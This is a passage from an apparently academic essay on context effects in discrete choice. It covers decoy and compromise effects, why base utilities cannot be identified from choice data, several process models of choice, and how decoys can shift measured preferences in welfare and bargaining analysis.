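These results are good evidence that the context terms improve prediction, but weaker evidence that menus change people's preferences. Nobody assigned the travel menus at random, so differences in taste between people who can and can't drive to work may look like menu effects, as with Wang's sushi restaurants. Neither paper reports holding out whole menus, so most of the test choices probably came from menus that also appeared in the training data. Predicting those choices is easier than predicting choices from a new combination of options.

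### A constant that no menu can fix

Suppose a researcher has fitted such a model, and then adds 1 to A's base utility and 1 to A's effect on every other option. On a menu without A, nothing changes. On a menu with A, every option's utility rises by 1, so the odds stay the same. The revised model makes the same prediction for every menu, yet the base utility gap between A and B is now larger by 1.

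Collecting more choices can't settle which version is right. People can only choose between A and B when both are on the menu, so the log-odds of choosing A over B always include any effects the two options have on each other. A's base utility is what A would be worth as the only option, but people would then have to choose A whatever it was worth, so their choice wouldn't reveal its base utility.

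We therefore have to fix the constant by convention. Suppose people divide evenly between A and B when only those two are on the menu, and adding D raises the log-odds of A over B from 0 to 0.9, about the size of the shift for car A in the 1982 experiment. Three reasonable conventions give three different base gaps.

| Reference | Base gap, A over B | Adjustment for the pair | Adjustment with D | Predicted log-odds |
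|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pair | 0 | 0 | +0.9 | 0 and 0.9 |
| The average of the two menus | 0.45 | −0.45 | +0.45 | 0 and 0.9 |
| The larger menu | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 and 0.9 |

The first row describes people who are indifferent between A and B until D distracts them. The last row describes people who prefer A by about 71 to 29 but don't show it in their choices when D is missing. Held-out data can't distinguish these descriptions because their predictions are identical.

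Using the pair as the reference avoids the influence of a third option, but A and B may still affect each other. An average across menus depends on which menus the researcher used. If a third menu also gave log-odds of 0.9, the average would rise to 0.6.

*A Customer Choice Model with HALO Effect* (Yousefi Maragheh, Chronopoulou and Davis, 2018) defines a product's baseline as customers' preference for it when everything is in stock, then estimates how the absence of each product changes preferences for the others. The estimated baseline is the logarithm of the ratio of the product's sales to the number of customers who bought nothing, counting only periods with the full range on offer. This definition is sensible for a retailer with a fixed range. But if the retailer permanently drops D, the baseline gap between A and B goes from 0.9 to 0, even though customers behave exactly as the model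 predicted.

Analysts can also make this choice without noticing, through the statistical software they use. When the data don't determine every parameter, Seshadri and colleagues recommend adding a penalty that selects the smallest parameters consistent with the observed choices. In the example above, an equal squared penalty on the base gap and the two adjustments gives a base gap of 0.3, which matches none of the three conventions.

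### The zero-sum rule

Seshadri and colleagues start from a decomposition with a unique answer, and obtain it by imposing two constraints. The base utilities of all the options must add up to zero, and so must the effects of each option on all the others. With three options $a$, $b$ and $c$, these constraints imply that

$$v_a-v_b=L_{ab}-\tfrac{1}{2}M_{ab}+\tfrac{1}{2}(L_{ac}-L_{bc}),$$

where $L$ is the log-odds between two options offered as a pair and $M$ is the log-odds between them on the menu of three. The base gap between $a$ and $b$ therefore depends on how each of them does against $c$.

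The base gap can also be more extreme than any preference people show. In an example that Seshadri and colleagues use to show how far preferences can reverse, people choose $a$ 80 per cent of the time from the menu of three, and $b$ and $c$ 10 per cent each. In pairs, $a$ wins only 11 per cent of the time against either rival, while $b$ and $c$ split evenly. The log-odds of $a$ over $b$ are −2.09 in the pair and 2.08 on the menu of three. The formula gives a base gap of −2.09 − 1.04 − 1.05, or −4.18, which corresponds to a split of more than 98 to 2 in favour of $b$, a stronger preference than any menu produces. In the example with A, B and D, the same rule gives −0.45 if A and B do equally well against D, so B has the higher base utility even though it is not chosen more often than A on either menu.

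The final form of their model has no separate base utilities. It subtracts each option's base utility from the utility of every other option instead of adding it to the option's own, which leaves the odds the same. Each remaining parameter combines an option's base utility with its effect on one other option.

The base term is just as dispensable in some neural networks. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) describes one that adds an option's base score to the average of its scores against each rival. Adding 1 to an option's base score and subtracting 1 from each of its scores against rivals leaves its total unchanged. The paper's other network scores each option against a summary of the whole menu and has no base term.

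### What the choices do determine

The combined parameters in the model with single-option effects can be recovered if the menus vary enough. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from every menu of two different sizes are enough, provided at least one of the sizes is neither two nor the total number of options. With ten options, for example, all the pairs and all the menus of three are enough. Choices from menus of a single size are never enough, however many the researcher collects. For other collections of menus, they give an exact test of whether the parameters can be recovered, based on the rank of a matrix built from the menus in the data.

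The assumption that only single options have effects is testable. With four options, the menus of two and three supply 14 independent log-odds, and the model has 11 parameters, so it can fail to fit. Yousefi Maragheh and colleagues' proof requires the full menu and every menu with exactly one product missing. Those menus supply as many log-odds as their model has parameters, so the model will fit them perfectly whether or not it is true, and testing it requires menus with at least two products missing. Their model also assumes that buying nothing has the same value on every menu. This can't be tested with choice data, because a menu that makes buying nothing more attractive produces the same choices as one that makes every product less attractive.

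Zhang and colleagues state plainly that the separate terms in the decomposition can't be determined from choice probabilities without further constraints. What can be determined is a combination they call the relative context effect. For A and B with nothing else on the menu, it is

$$\bigl(v_A+v_A(B)\bigr)-\bigl(v_B+v_B(A)\bigr),$$

which is simply the log-odds in the pair. For D, it is the change in those log-odds when D joins the pair. If the data include every menu that contains both A and B, all such quantities have a single correct value. In the example, they are 0 and 0.9, with no further number behind them.

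Even so, the first of these is easy to overinterpret. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with invented market shares for soft drinks, taken from earlier work. When only Pepsi and Coke are offered, Pepsi wins 98 to 2, which gives log-odds of 3.89. They interpret this as an inherent preference for Pepsi "regardless of context". But Pepsi and Coke each split evenly with 7-Up. If the drinks had fixed utilities and no effects on each other, those even splits would imply a utility gap of 0 between the two colas. The shares were invented to represent people who first decide whether they want a cola, and then nearly always take Pepsi if both are available. A slight preference between near-substitutes would be enough to produce that pattern, so the 3.89 may be a poor measure of how much anyone would mind getting a Coke.

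These pairwise log-odds don't add up, which proves that fixed utilities alone can't explain the pairs. But log-odds that did add up wouldn't rule out context effects. If A's presence raised every rival's utility by 1, the pairwise log-odds could still add up perfectly, and every base gap between A and a rival would be 1 higher than the log-odds for that pair.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that two models can make nearly the same predictions while dividing utility very differently between the effects of small and large groups of options. They trained an ordinary neural network and a version of DeepHalo limited to the effects of single options and pairs. On simulated choices that involved no effects of larger groups, both models gave the chosen option a typical probability of about 91 per cent. The researchers then split the ordinary network's utilities into terms and kept only those for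 single options and pairs. The probability fell to 47 per cent, which shows that the network's predictions had relied heavily on terms for larger groups.

*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) gives a general criterion for such cases. A quantity can have a single recoverable value only if it stays the same under every change to the unknowns that leaves the whole model intact. Otherwise, any value the researcher reports comes from the convention. Gao compares this with temperature, where a rise from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000 per cent in Celsius but 3.6 per cent in kelvins.

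Predicted choice shares pass this test. The utility gap in the ordinary logit model also passes once the analyst has fixed the amount of noise, because the only change still allowed is adding the same constant to every option's utility, which leaves the gap unchanged. If the model lets options affect one another, the analyst can also raise A's base utility alone, so the base gap fails the test. The analyst can make the gap recoverable again by assuming that A and B don't affect each other, but that assumption is the part of IIA that the model was meant to relax.

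### When a neutral baseline exists

A base utility is easier to defend when the researcher can remove the influence being studied. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, study shops that keep the same products on display but highlight some of them, for instance with a "best seller" label. In their model, highlighting a product adds to its value. The researcher can observe choices with no product highlighted and use them as a baseline. In the logit version of the model, choices with up to two products highlighted determine each product's utility with and without a highlight, apart from a constant common to all the utilities.

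The assumptions can also fail. Suppose people choose product $a$ 70 per cent of the time with no highlights, 45 per cent when either $b$ or $c$ is highlighted, and 10 per cent when both are. Under the assumptions, the share of people who would choose $a$ with no highlights but abandon it whether the highlight was on $b$ alone or on $c$ alone would be 70 − 45 − 45 + 10, or −10 per cent. A share cannot be negative, so the highlights must be doing something other than raising the value of the products that carry them.

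A shop can remove a label from a bicycle and leave the bicycle on display, but it can't remove the \$500 bicycle and still ask people whether they prefer it to the \$900 one. Even in Cheung and Masatlioglu's model, the plain utilities describe choices from one fixed menu and already include any effects the products have on one another.

### Predicting choices without a preference to recover

A model can predict choices well even when its parameters can't be recovered. Seshadri and colleagues also tested their model on 3,355 sets of three nature photographs, from which people had picked the one least like the other two. Because every menu had three photographs, their theorem implies that the choices could not determine the parameters, so they used a penalty to select one solution. The model still predicted held-out choices better than the logit model. The task also has no stable ranking to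 recover, since a beach is the odd one out when shown with two mountains but not when shown with a mountain and another beach.

In *Comparison-Based Choices*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander (2017) consider a person who always picks the option in a particular position, such as the middle one of three. They prove that a researcher who doesn't know the order of the options, or which position the person favours, can learn to predict every choice with about as many questions as it takes to sort a list.

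Suppose five cameras are numbered from cheapest to most expensive, and a person offered any three always picks the middle-priced one. The researcher offers cameras 1, 2 and 3, then replaces her first pick with camera 4 and her second with camera 5. She picks 2, then 3, then 4, which leaves cameras 1 and 5, the two she will never pick from any menu of three. If the researcher now keeps camera 1 on every menu and varies the other two, she picks 2 over 3 and 3 over 4, as if she preferred cheaper cameras. If the researcher keeps camera 5 on every menu instead, she picks 4 over 3 and 3 over 2, as if she preferred more expensive ones.

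Either set of answers leads to correct predictions for all ten menus of three, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that the researcher has no principled way to decide which of the unchosen options to keep. Real buyers are less mechanical than this, but the example shows that accurate predictions alone don't show that a hidden ranking exists, let alone how large the gaps in it are.

This may not matter to a shop deciding what to stock, because the shop needs to know what people will buy from each possible range. Developers who train reward models, however, want the value of an answer on a menu of one, because the finished chatbot usually shows its user one answer at a time. That value is the base utility. Their records mostly consist of pairs, and menus of a single size can't determine how answers affect one another. The developers can therefore get the base utility from these records only by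 assuming that neither answer in a pair changed how people saw the other.

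## Models of how context effects arise, and what each takes the stable value to be

Context terms measure how far an added option moves the odds, but they don't explain why. Psychologists and economists have built models of the steps behind a choice, and they disagree about whether a stable value underlies it.

### Counting wins

Noguchi and Stewart (2018), in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, do without utilities. They assume that people compare two options on one attribute at a time and count the wins. A car that is cheaper than another gains one point, whether it is \$3,000 cheaper or \$10,000 cheaper, as long as the difference is large enough to notice. The person chooses once one option's count is far enough ahead of the average. Option $A$ gains points at the rate

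$$r_A=\sum_i e(A_i)\times\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{X}w(A_i,X_i).$$

Here $e(A_i)$ is the chance that the person examines $A$'s level of attribute $i$, and $w(A_i,X_i)$ is the chance that this level beats another level $X_i$. The second sum runs over the $m_i$ other levels she has in mind. She is more likely to examine a level that has close neighbours. With the settings in Noguchi and Stewart's examples, she notices a 10 per cent advantage half the time and a 20 per cent advantage almost always.

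Suppose car A uses little fuel but is expensive, car B is cheap but uses more fuel, and people choose them equally often. The decoy, D, is slightly worse than A on both attributes. In Noguchi and Stewart's model, the cars have the following chances of winning each comparison, with those above 0.99 rounded to 1.

| Car examined | Compared with | Wins on price | Wins on fuel efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
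| A | B | 0 | 1 |
| A | D | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| B | A | 1 | 0 |
| B | D | 1 | 0 |
| D | A | 0 | 0 |
| D | B | 0 | 0.98 |

Without D, each of the other cars wins half its comparisons. With D, car B still wins half, because it beats D on price and loses on fuel. Car A now wins 55 per cent, because it can beat D on both. People also examine A more often than B because A is close to D. Both changes make people more likely to choose A, which produces the decoy effect.

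The same rules produce the compromise and similarity effects. A middle option wins half its comparisons, as the extremes do, but people examine it most often because it is near both of them. Two near-duplicates rarely gain points from each other because their differences are too small to notice, so a dissimilar option gains points faster.

The example also overstates D's share of choices. One win decides the choice at these settings, so D would get 19 per cent if people examined every level equally often, compared with 2 per cent in the 1982 retest. Requiring a larger lead would reduce D's share.

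Noguchi and Stewart tested the model on consumer products described by two attributes. They dropped 150 of 503 participants for choosing an obviously worse option in a control question. The remaining 353 showed all three context effects, and the model reproduced the pattern, though it underestimated the decoy effect. Two rival models predicted the choices about equally well, so the choice shares don't show that people count wins. In one rival model, similar options inhibit each other, and in the other, people weight small differences more heavily than large ones.

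The levels a person has in mind can include ones she remembers. To test this, Stewart and colleagues offered shoppers leaving a supermarket a choice between a 55 per cent chance of £0.50 and a 15 per cent chance of £1.50. The more prices on a shopper's receipt fell between the two prizes, the more likely she was to choose the £1.50 gamble. In another experiment, they varied the sums of money that people saw across a series of questions. When the sums were £0, £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500, a prize of £200 was larger than five of the seven. When they rose in steps of £100 from £0 to £500, it was larger than only two of the six. People's apparent willingness to take risks changed with the sums, as the model predicts.

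In this model, the only stable preferences are simple ones, such as preferring a lower price to a higher one. The parameters describe attention, sensitivity to differences and how far ahead an option must be before a person chooses it. These parameters, a menu and a set of memories together determine the log-odds of choosing one option over another, but the log-odds don't reflect an underlying utility gap that a researcher could recover.

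### The decoy as evidence

Howes and colleagues assume that options do have stable values, but that people can't calculate them accurately. They model choices among gambles, in which option $i$ pays $v_i$ with probability $p_i$. The chooser has a rough estimate of each gamble's value, $M_i=p_i^{\alpha}U(v_i)+\text{noise}$, where $\alpha$ allows for distorted probabilities and $U$ is the utility of money. She also notices which probabilities and prizes are larger than others, with occasional mistakes. If $R$ stands for these rankings, she chooses the gamble with the highest

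$$E\left[\,p_i v_i \mid M,R\,\right],$$

which is its expected value given everything she has observed.

An inferior option can be informative. Suppose A, B and D come at random from the same pool, and the chooser knows nothing about them except that B is better than D. Before she learned this, B had an even chance of being better than A. Three of the six possible orders put B above D: B–A–D, B–D–A and A–B–D. B beats A in two of these, so the probability that B is better than A is now 2/3. She should choose B, even if she would have chosen A if offered only A and B.

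In simulations with random gambles, choosers who used both kinds of information earned more on average than those who used only rough estimates, whenever the estimates were noisy. The model produces all three context effects, and its similarity effect is ordinary substitution between near-duplicates.

Howes and colleagues fitted the model to an experiment by Wedell. People chose twice between the same two gambles, such as an 83 per cent chance of \$12 and a 67 per cent chance of \$15, once with a decoy that was worse than the first gamble and once with a decoy that was worse than the second. In about 20 per cent of these pairs of choices, people chose the gamble that dominated the decoy both times. After the researchers adjusted three parameters, the model matched the observed rates to within about 1.2 percentage points. It also correctly predicted no overall effect when the decoy's position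 favoured neither gamble.

The argument that this is rational depends on where the decoy came from. A seller can make a worse version of either option, so if a seller chose the decoy, learning that B beats D is no evidence about whether B beats A, and the probability that it does stays at 1/2. Favoring B because it beats D can therefore mislead people when someone has designed the menu, even though the same habit improves choices from random menus.

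The stable value here is cardinal, but the researcher calculates it from the description of the gamble rather than from people's choices. A 67 per cent chance of \$15 is worth \$10.05 on average, whatever anyone picks. The fitted parameters describe noise and how people weigh probabilities. To apply the model to bicycles, a researcher would have to specify how value depends on price and quality and what range of bicycles buyers expect to see, and the utility gaps would depend on those assumptions.

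In another Bayesian model, the value that drives choice depends on context even when people observe rewards accurately. *A unifying Bayesian account of contextual effects in value-based choice* (Rigoli, Mathys and colleagues, 2017) defines this value as $V=g(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward, $\mu$ is the reward the person expected, and $g$ depends on her uncertainty. With $g$ at 0.5, a reward of 10 has a value of 5 if she expected nothing and 1 if she expected 8. Only $R$ is the same in both contexts. Howes and colleagues would say that the chooser has learned something about an option's value, whereas in this model the value itself changes with the reward she expected.

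### Stable utilities and unequal comparisons

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, which they revised in October 2026, also assume stable utilities. They add a theory of which comparisons are difficult. A comparison is easy if one option is better on every attribute, and hard if large advantages and large disadvantages nearly cancel. For a pair of options, the probability of choosing $x$ is

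$$p(x,\{x,y\})=G\!\left(\frac{U(x)-U(y)}{\sum_k|\beta_k(x_k-y_k)|}\right),\qquad U(x)=\sum_k\beta_k x_k.$$

The weight $\beta_k$ is the value of one unit of attribute $k$. The top of the fraction is the utility gap, and the bottom is the total of all the differences, ignoring their direction. $G$ turns the ratio into a probability. When the ratio $r$ is positive, Shubatt and Yang use

$$G(r)=(1-\kappa)-(0.5-\kappa)(1-r)^{\gamma},$$

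where $\kappa$ is the error rate when one option dominates the other, and $\gamma$ sets the shape of the curve.

Suppose each point of quality is worth \$25 to a buyer. The \$900 bicycle's 20 extra points are worth \$500, and it costs \$400 more than the \$500 bicycle, so the gap is \$100 in its favour. The differences total \$900, so the ratio is 0.11. If the \$500 bicycle is instead compared with one that costs \$525 and scores 65, the gap is again \$100, but the differences total only \$150, so the ratio is 0.67. The choice probabilities below use Shubatt and Yang's estimates for choices between phone plans, with $\kappa$ at 0.09 and $\gamma$ at 2.36.

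| Comparison | Utility gap | Ratio | Chooses better bicycle | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$900, quality 80, over \$500, quality 60 | \$100 | 0.11 | 60% | 0.40 |
| \$525, quality 65, over \$500, quality 60 | \$100 | 0.67 | 88% | 1.99 |
| \$499, quality 60, over \$500, quality 60 | \$1 | 1 | 91% | 2.31 |

The log-odds are five times as large in the second row as in the first, although the gap is the same. They are largest in the third row, where the gap is \$1. If this model is right, log-odds can be a very poor measure of preference strength even when the menu has only two options.

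Yet this model supports cardinal utility more than the other three do. People split evenly between two options only when the options have equal utility, so a researcher can find how much extra quality offsets a \$400 higher price. Shubatt and Yang prove that choices from pairs determine all the attribute weights up to a common scale, which fixes the size of every utility gap relative to the others. This method works only if the weights stay the same from one question to the next, and Simonson and Tversky's experiments with earlier menus give reason to doubt that they do.

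With three options, the model explains the decoy effect much as Howes and colleagues do. If a chooser can't tell how $x$ compares with $y$, but can see that $y$ beats $z$, she counts this in favour of $y$. She may then choose $y$ more than half the time even if $x$ is better. Shubatt and Yang list decoy effects among the patterns the model explains, but not the compromise or similarity effects.

Their main experiment with product attributes is unusual because they knew the true utility gaps between options. In each of the 662 questions, people chose a phone plan for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and they earned more if they chose the plan that cost less overall. When people saw the same question twice, they chose differently about 5 per cent of the time if one plan nearly dominated the other, and more than four times as often in the hardest comparisons.

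A logit model based on the true savings explained 0.1 per cent of the variation in choice rates between questions. Shubatt and Yang's model explained 32 per cent with two parameters and 36 per cent with three. The savings might have explained more if they had varied more widely, but the experiment is still strong evidence that choice frequencies can fail to track the size of a known gap between options.

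Asking for prices doesn't avoid the problem. In another experiment, Shubatt and Yang compared lotteries such as a 19 per cent chance of \$23.50 and a 94 per cent chance of \$4.75, which both pay about \$4.47 on average. People usually chose the safer one. Some participants instead chose between each lottery and a list of sums of money, and their median valuation was \$1.50 higher for the risky lottery. Others chose between each lottery and a list of chances of winning \$24, and their median valuation was 28 percentage points higher for the safer one. Shubatt and Yang argue that people who find an option hard to compare with a list tend to value it near the middle of the list. Changing what was on the list therefore reversed which lottery was valued more, even though both valuations were supposed to be cardinal.

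### A ranking from changes in the odds

Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, suppose that people sometimes deliberate and sometimes choose automatically. When they deliberate, which happens with probability $\alpha$, they always take the best option on the menu. Otherwise they follow Luce's rule, with strengths $w$ that may reflect familiarity or prominence rather than value:

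$$p(x,S)=(1-\alpha)\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y\in S}w(y)}+\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[x\text{ is best in }S].$$

The last term is $\alpha$ for the best option on menu $S$ and zero for the rest.

In one of their examples, the option that people choose least often is the best. Option $x$ gets 40 per cent of choices when paired with either $y$ or $z$. When all three are on the menu, $x$ gets 31 per cent and the others get 34 per cent each. Ranking the options by popularity would put $x$ last, but its odds against each of the others rise from about 0.67 in a pair to about 0.91 in the menu of three, which suggests that it should not be last.

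| Odds | In the pair | With the third option added |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ to $y$ | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| $y$ to $z$ | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| $z$ to $x$ | 1.50 | 1.09 |

When $z$ joins $x$ and $y$, it takes automatic choices from both, but $x$ keeps all its deliberate choices, so its odds against $y$ rise. When $x$ joins $y$ and $z$, $y$ is no longer the best option and loses the deliberate choices it had in the pair, so its odds against $z$ fall. In this model, only the order $x$, $y$, $z$ produces this pattern of one rise and two falls. The shares imply that $\alpha$ is 0.2. If a fourth option as strong as $y$ and $z$ is added, the model predicts that $x$ will become the most popular, with 28 per cent of choices against 24 per cent for each of the others.

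Choices from pairs and triples are enough to identify $\alpha$, the relative strengths and the deliberate ranking. The ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than another, because a person who deliberates takes the best option however small its advantage. The strengths do have magnitudes, but they describe automatic choice. In the example, they favour $y$ over $x$ by ln 3, or 1.10, although the deliberate ranking puts $x$ first.

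The basic model satisfies regularity, so it can't explain a decoy that raises its target's share. It also implies that adding any inferior option to a pair helps the same member of the pair. In the olive oil experiment, each decoy instead helped the full bottle of its own size. Masatlioglu and Vu's extended version, in which products are sometimes unavailable, can violate regularity.

The basic model can explain why adding a blue bus takes few people from the car, but it does so without using resemblance. If the car is the favourite in deliberate choices, it keeps those choices whatever options are added. The model also gives middle options no special role. Evidence for the model includes its better fit than logit, nested logit and two probit models to an existing set of choices between earlier and later payments.

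The ranking's meaning also depends on how the person is assumed to deliberate. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the same equation could describe someone who follows a recommended ranking with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise chooses by Luce's rule. In that case, $x$ is only the option that someone else ranked first. The choices would be the same either way, so they can't be used to tell whose ranking the calculation has recovered.

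### What fitting, response times and eye movements add

A proof that choices identify a model's parameters assumes unlimited data. To check whether a realistic amount is enough, researchers run parameter-recovery tests, in which they simulate choices from known parameters, fit the model to those choices and see whether the estimates match the original parameters. Guevara's simulation with past choices was one such test, and it recovered tradeoffs between attributes better than strengths of preference.

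The dual-system ranking depends on getting the direction of three changes in log-odds right, which takes a lot of data. In the example, adding $z$ raises the log-odds of $x$ over $y$ by 0.32. With 100 choices from the pair and 100 from the menu of three, the standard error of that change is also 0.32, so a researcher would find a fall instead of a rise about one time in six.

Noguchi and Stewart's fitted parameters are also imprecise. The 95 per cent interval runs from 3 to 148 for the parameter that sets how sharply people distinguish large advantages from small ones, and from 0.15 to 2.26 for the one that sets the effect of similarity on attention. Very different parameter values are therefore compatible with the same choices, so it is risky to interpret any one value as a fact about the chooser.

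People often decide quickly when they have a clear favourite, so response times may offer a separate measure of preference strength, but the evidence is mixed. In Shubatt and Yang's phone experiment, the typical response time fell from about 20 seconds for the hardest comparisons to 12 for the easiest. Once they accounted for difficulty, the size of the saving had no detectable effect on response times. Response times and choice rates both depended on the same ratio, so combining them would not have revealed the size of the saving. In choices between payments at different dates, however, each extra dollar of estimated value made people about 0.2 seconds faster, even after accounting for difficulty.

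Several experiments have found that time pressure weakens context effects. This is evidence against treating every context effect as a careless error, because time pressure should strengthen effects that come from hasty shortcuts. Noguchi and Stewart explain the weakening by saying that people have time for fewer comparisons, while Howes and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry make more mistakes about which attributes are better. The experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations.

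In an earlier study by Noguchi and Stewart, people's eyes moved most often between the two most similar options. This supports the assumption that people compare options in pairs and pay extra attention to similar ones, but it doesn't show that options have no overall value.

Molter, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, tracked the eyes of 40 people choosing among three gambles. When the menu included a decoy, the target received 56 per cent of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor. The compromise effect was weaker, at 53 per cent, and could have been due to chance. People also spent slightly more of their viewing time on targets than on competitors, by 1.4 percentage points with a decoy and 2.2 with an extreme option. The model that best fitted their choices gives each gamble a value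 but discounts it while the person is looking elsewhere. For people with strong decoy effects, the researchers also had to let similar options inhibit each other.

A model like this could in principle use gaze to separate an option's value from the attention it received. But people also look more at an option when they are about to choose it. If a decoy makes someone prefer the target, and she then looks at the target longer, subtracting the effect of gaze would remove part of her preference along with the distortion.

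### Which choices should count

These models differ on what the stable value is, so someone who wants to act on people's preferences has to decide which choices reflect those preferences. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule in 2009. One option counts as better than another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. If choices conflict across menus, the rule leaves the options unranked. Researchers can set aside a choice if they have independent evidence that the chooser misunderstood the options.

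The rule applies to definite choices. In most of the experiments here, some people chose each option, so the rule taken literally would rank almost nothing. A natural adaptation is to rank one option above another if more people choose it in every menu that contains both. The table applies this version to some of the earlier results and to invented examples.

| First option over second | Lowest log-odds | Highest log-odds | Ranking |
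|---|---|---|---|
| \$900 bicycle over \$500 bicycle (invented) | 0.28 | 1.24 | \$900 bicycle is better |
| Middle camera over cheapest camera | 0 | 0.95 | Middle camera is at least as good |
| Big bottle of olive oil over small bottle | −1.39 | 0.84 | None |
| 12-hour battery over 14-hour battery | −0.41 | 0.66 | None |
| Popular message over unpopular message (invented) | −0.29 | 0.41 | None |

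The rule needs no theory of how people choose, because a ranking that holds across every menu doesn't depend on whether decoys work through attention, inference or counted wins. But it leaves many pairs unranked, and for the pairs it does rank, it doesn't show how strong the preference is. A researcher could at most add a range of strengths, such as 0.28 to 1.24 for the bicycles, and testing more menus can widen that range but not narrow it.

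The rule can also discard a preference that never changed. For example, it leaves the two kinds of message unranked even though the majority wants the popular kind on every menu. Agreement across menus does not guarantee the right answer either. In Masatlioglu and Vu's example, $x$ is the least popular option on every observed menu, so the adapted rule ranks it last, even though the deliberating chooser ranks it first.

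Relying on one model avoids these gaps. If Shubatt and Yang's model is right, a researcher can calculate how much better one bicycle is than another and need not revise the answer when a decoy is added. But the answer depends on a theory that the choice data may not confirm. Three models that assume different processes predicted Noguchi and Stewart's data about equally well, so a researcher could pick the wrong one and report precise utility differences for people whose choices came from a different process.

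Another approach is to estimate the stable value from choices on one menu. This gives a number without requiring a full theory, but the researcher needs a reason for choosing that menu, and the models have different implications for which is best. In Shubatt and Yang's model, choices between two options are noisy, but people choose the better one more than half the time. Pairs therefore give the right order, while adding a third option can reverse it. In Howes and colleagues' model, people choose better on average when they use the information a third option provides, which favours the larger menu as long as nobody designed it to steer their choice. Shubatt and Yang decline to recommend one method of measurement for every purpose.

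They suggest that distorted measurements can still be useful for comparisons if the distortion is the same for each. Suppose two people have utility gaps of 0.2 and 0.8 between the same options, and a decoy adds 0.9 to both. The measured gaps are 1.1 and 1.7. The second person's preference is still stronger by 0.6, but it now looks about one and a half times as strong as the first person's instead of four times. Even the comparison of differences depends on the decoy affecting both people equally, which is unlikely if one of them has already made up her mind.

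## Choosing the menu to change the measured intensity

A decoy that changes only one person's answers matters most when a decision weighs her utilities against someone else's. Suppose two people must agree on plan X or plan Y, and no agreement is worth 0 to both. Person 1 values X at 2 and Y at 1. Person 2 values X at 1 and Y at 1.8. Nash's bargaining solution is the plan with the larger product of gains, which is X (2.0 versus 1.8).

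Whoever measures person 2's preferences could put a decoy for Y in her menus. In the clearest numerical experiments, decoys moved the gap between X and Y by 0.8 to 1.0, so suppose her gap widens by 0.9. Her choices can't show whether Y has gone up or X has gone down, but the distinction doesn't matter in this case.

| Person 2's record | Her X | Her Y | Product for X | Product for Y | Sum for X | Sum for Y |
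|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a decoy | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Decoy's effect credited to Y | 1 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Decoy's effect taken from X | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| All her utilities multiplied by 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

With the decoy, the Nash solution is Y either way. Measured by the original utilities, person 2 gains 0.8 from the switch and person 1 loses 1.

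The last row multiplies all of person 2's utilities by 1.5. This raises both products by half, so Nash's solution still picks X, but a rule that adds the two people's utilities switches from X to Y. This kind of inflation could happen without a decoy, because log-odds grow when a person's answers become less noisy. Adding utilities therefore gives more weight to people who answer more consistently. Nash's solution prevents that, but it doesn't protect against a decoy that widens one utility gap and leaves the others unchanged.

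Y would overtake X even with a much smaller shift, as long as the decoy adds more than 0.2 to person 2's value for Y or takes more than 0.1 from her value for X. With a shift of 0.15, the outcome depends on the analyst's convention. X wins by 2.0 to 1.95 if the analyst adds the shift to her value for Y, but Y wins by 1.8 to 1.7 if the analyst subtracts it from her value for X.

Person 1 could respond by adding a decoy for X to his own menus. If it also adds 0.9 to his gap, X wins again, by 2.9 to 2.7 or by 0.2 to 0.18, depending on the convention. This works only if he knows about the other decoy and can find one about as strong.

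The example assumes that utilities from choice frequencies can stand in for the lottery-based utilities in Nash's theory. It also assumes that someone has measured each plan against no agreement, since choices between X and Y reveal only the difference between their utilities. Both assumptions are questionable, but neither makes the decoy less of a problem.

### Decoys in real bargaining

*The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2021) tested whether adding options changes what bargainers agree on. In the first of two experiments, 272 people each played 22 games, changing partners after every game. Both partners saw the same two or three contracts, which stated how many points each partner would get. They had 120 seconds to chat and make offers. If both clicked on the same contract, they had a deal, and otherwise neither got anything. Three randomly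 chosen games were paid in real money, at 20 points to the pound.

With fixed payoffs like these, Nash's solution predicts no decoy effect, because a contract's product depends only on its own payoffs, and a contract that is worse for both people than another always has a smaller product. Fallback bargaining predicts an effect every time. In this theory, the two people look for a contract that both rank first and, if there is none, for one that both rank first or second. With only two contracts and opposite rankings, neither contract has an advantage. Adding a contract that is worse than B for both people, but better than A for one of them, pushes A to the bottom of that person's ranking, so B is the only contract in both people's top two. Adding an extreme contract that makes B the middle one has the same effect.

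The table shows some results from the second experiment, which had about 128 pairs of people per game. Each contract lists the points for the two partners, and the shifts in log-odds are calculated from the published shares.

| Target | Rival | Added contract | Target's share before | Target's share after | Shift in log-odds, target to rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 40–60 | 80–20 (extreme) | 46% | 54% | 0.36 |
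| 60–40 | 40–60 | 50–30 (dominated) | 46% | 52% | 0.30 |
| 65–55 | 40–120 | 120–40 (extreme) | 72% | 81% | 0.91 |
| 65–55 | 40–120 | 55–45 (dominated) | 72% | 89% | 0.99 |
| 95–65 | 60–140 | 140–60 (extreme) | 66% | 72% | 0.94 |
| 95–65 | 60–140 | 85–55 (dominated) | 66% | 86% | 1.33 |

Galeotti and colleagues count an effect only if the target's share of all games rises, including games that end without a deal. By that standard, the 50–30 and 140–60 contracts had no significant effect. But the odds between the two original contracts changed by almost one unit when the researchers added the 140–60 contract. Players agreed on it in 9 per cent of games, while the 60–140 contract's share fell from 30 to 12.5 per cent.

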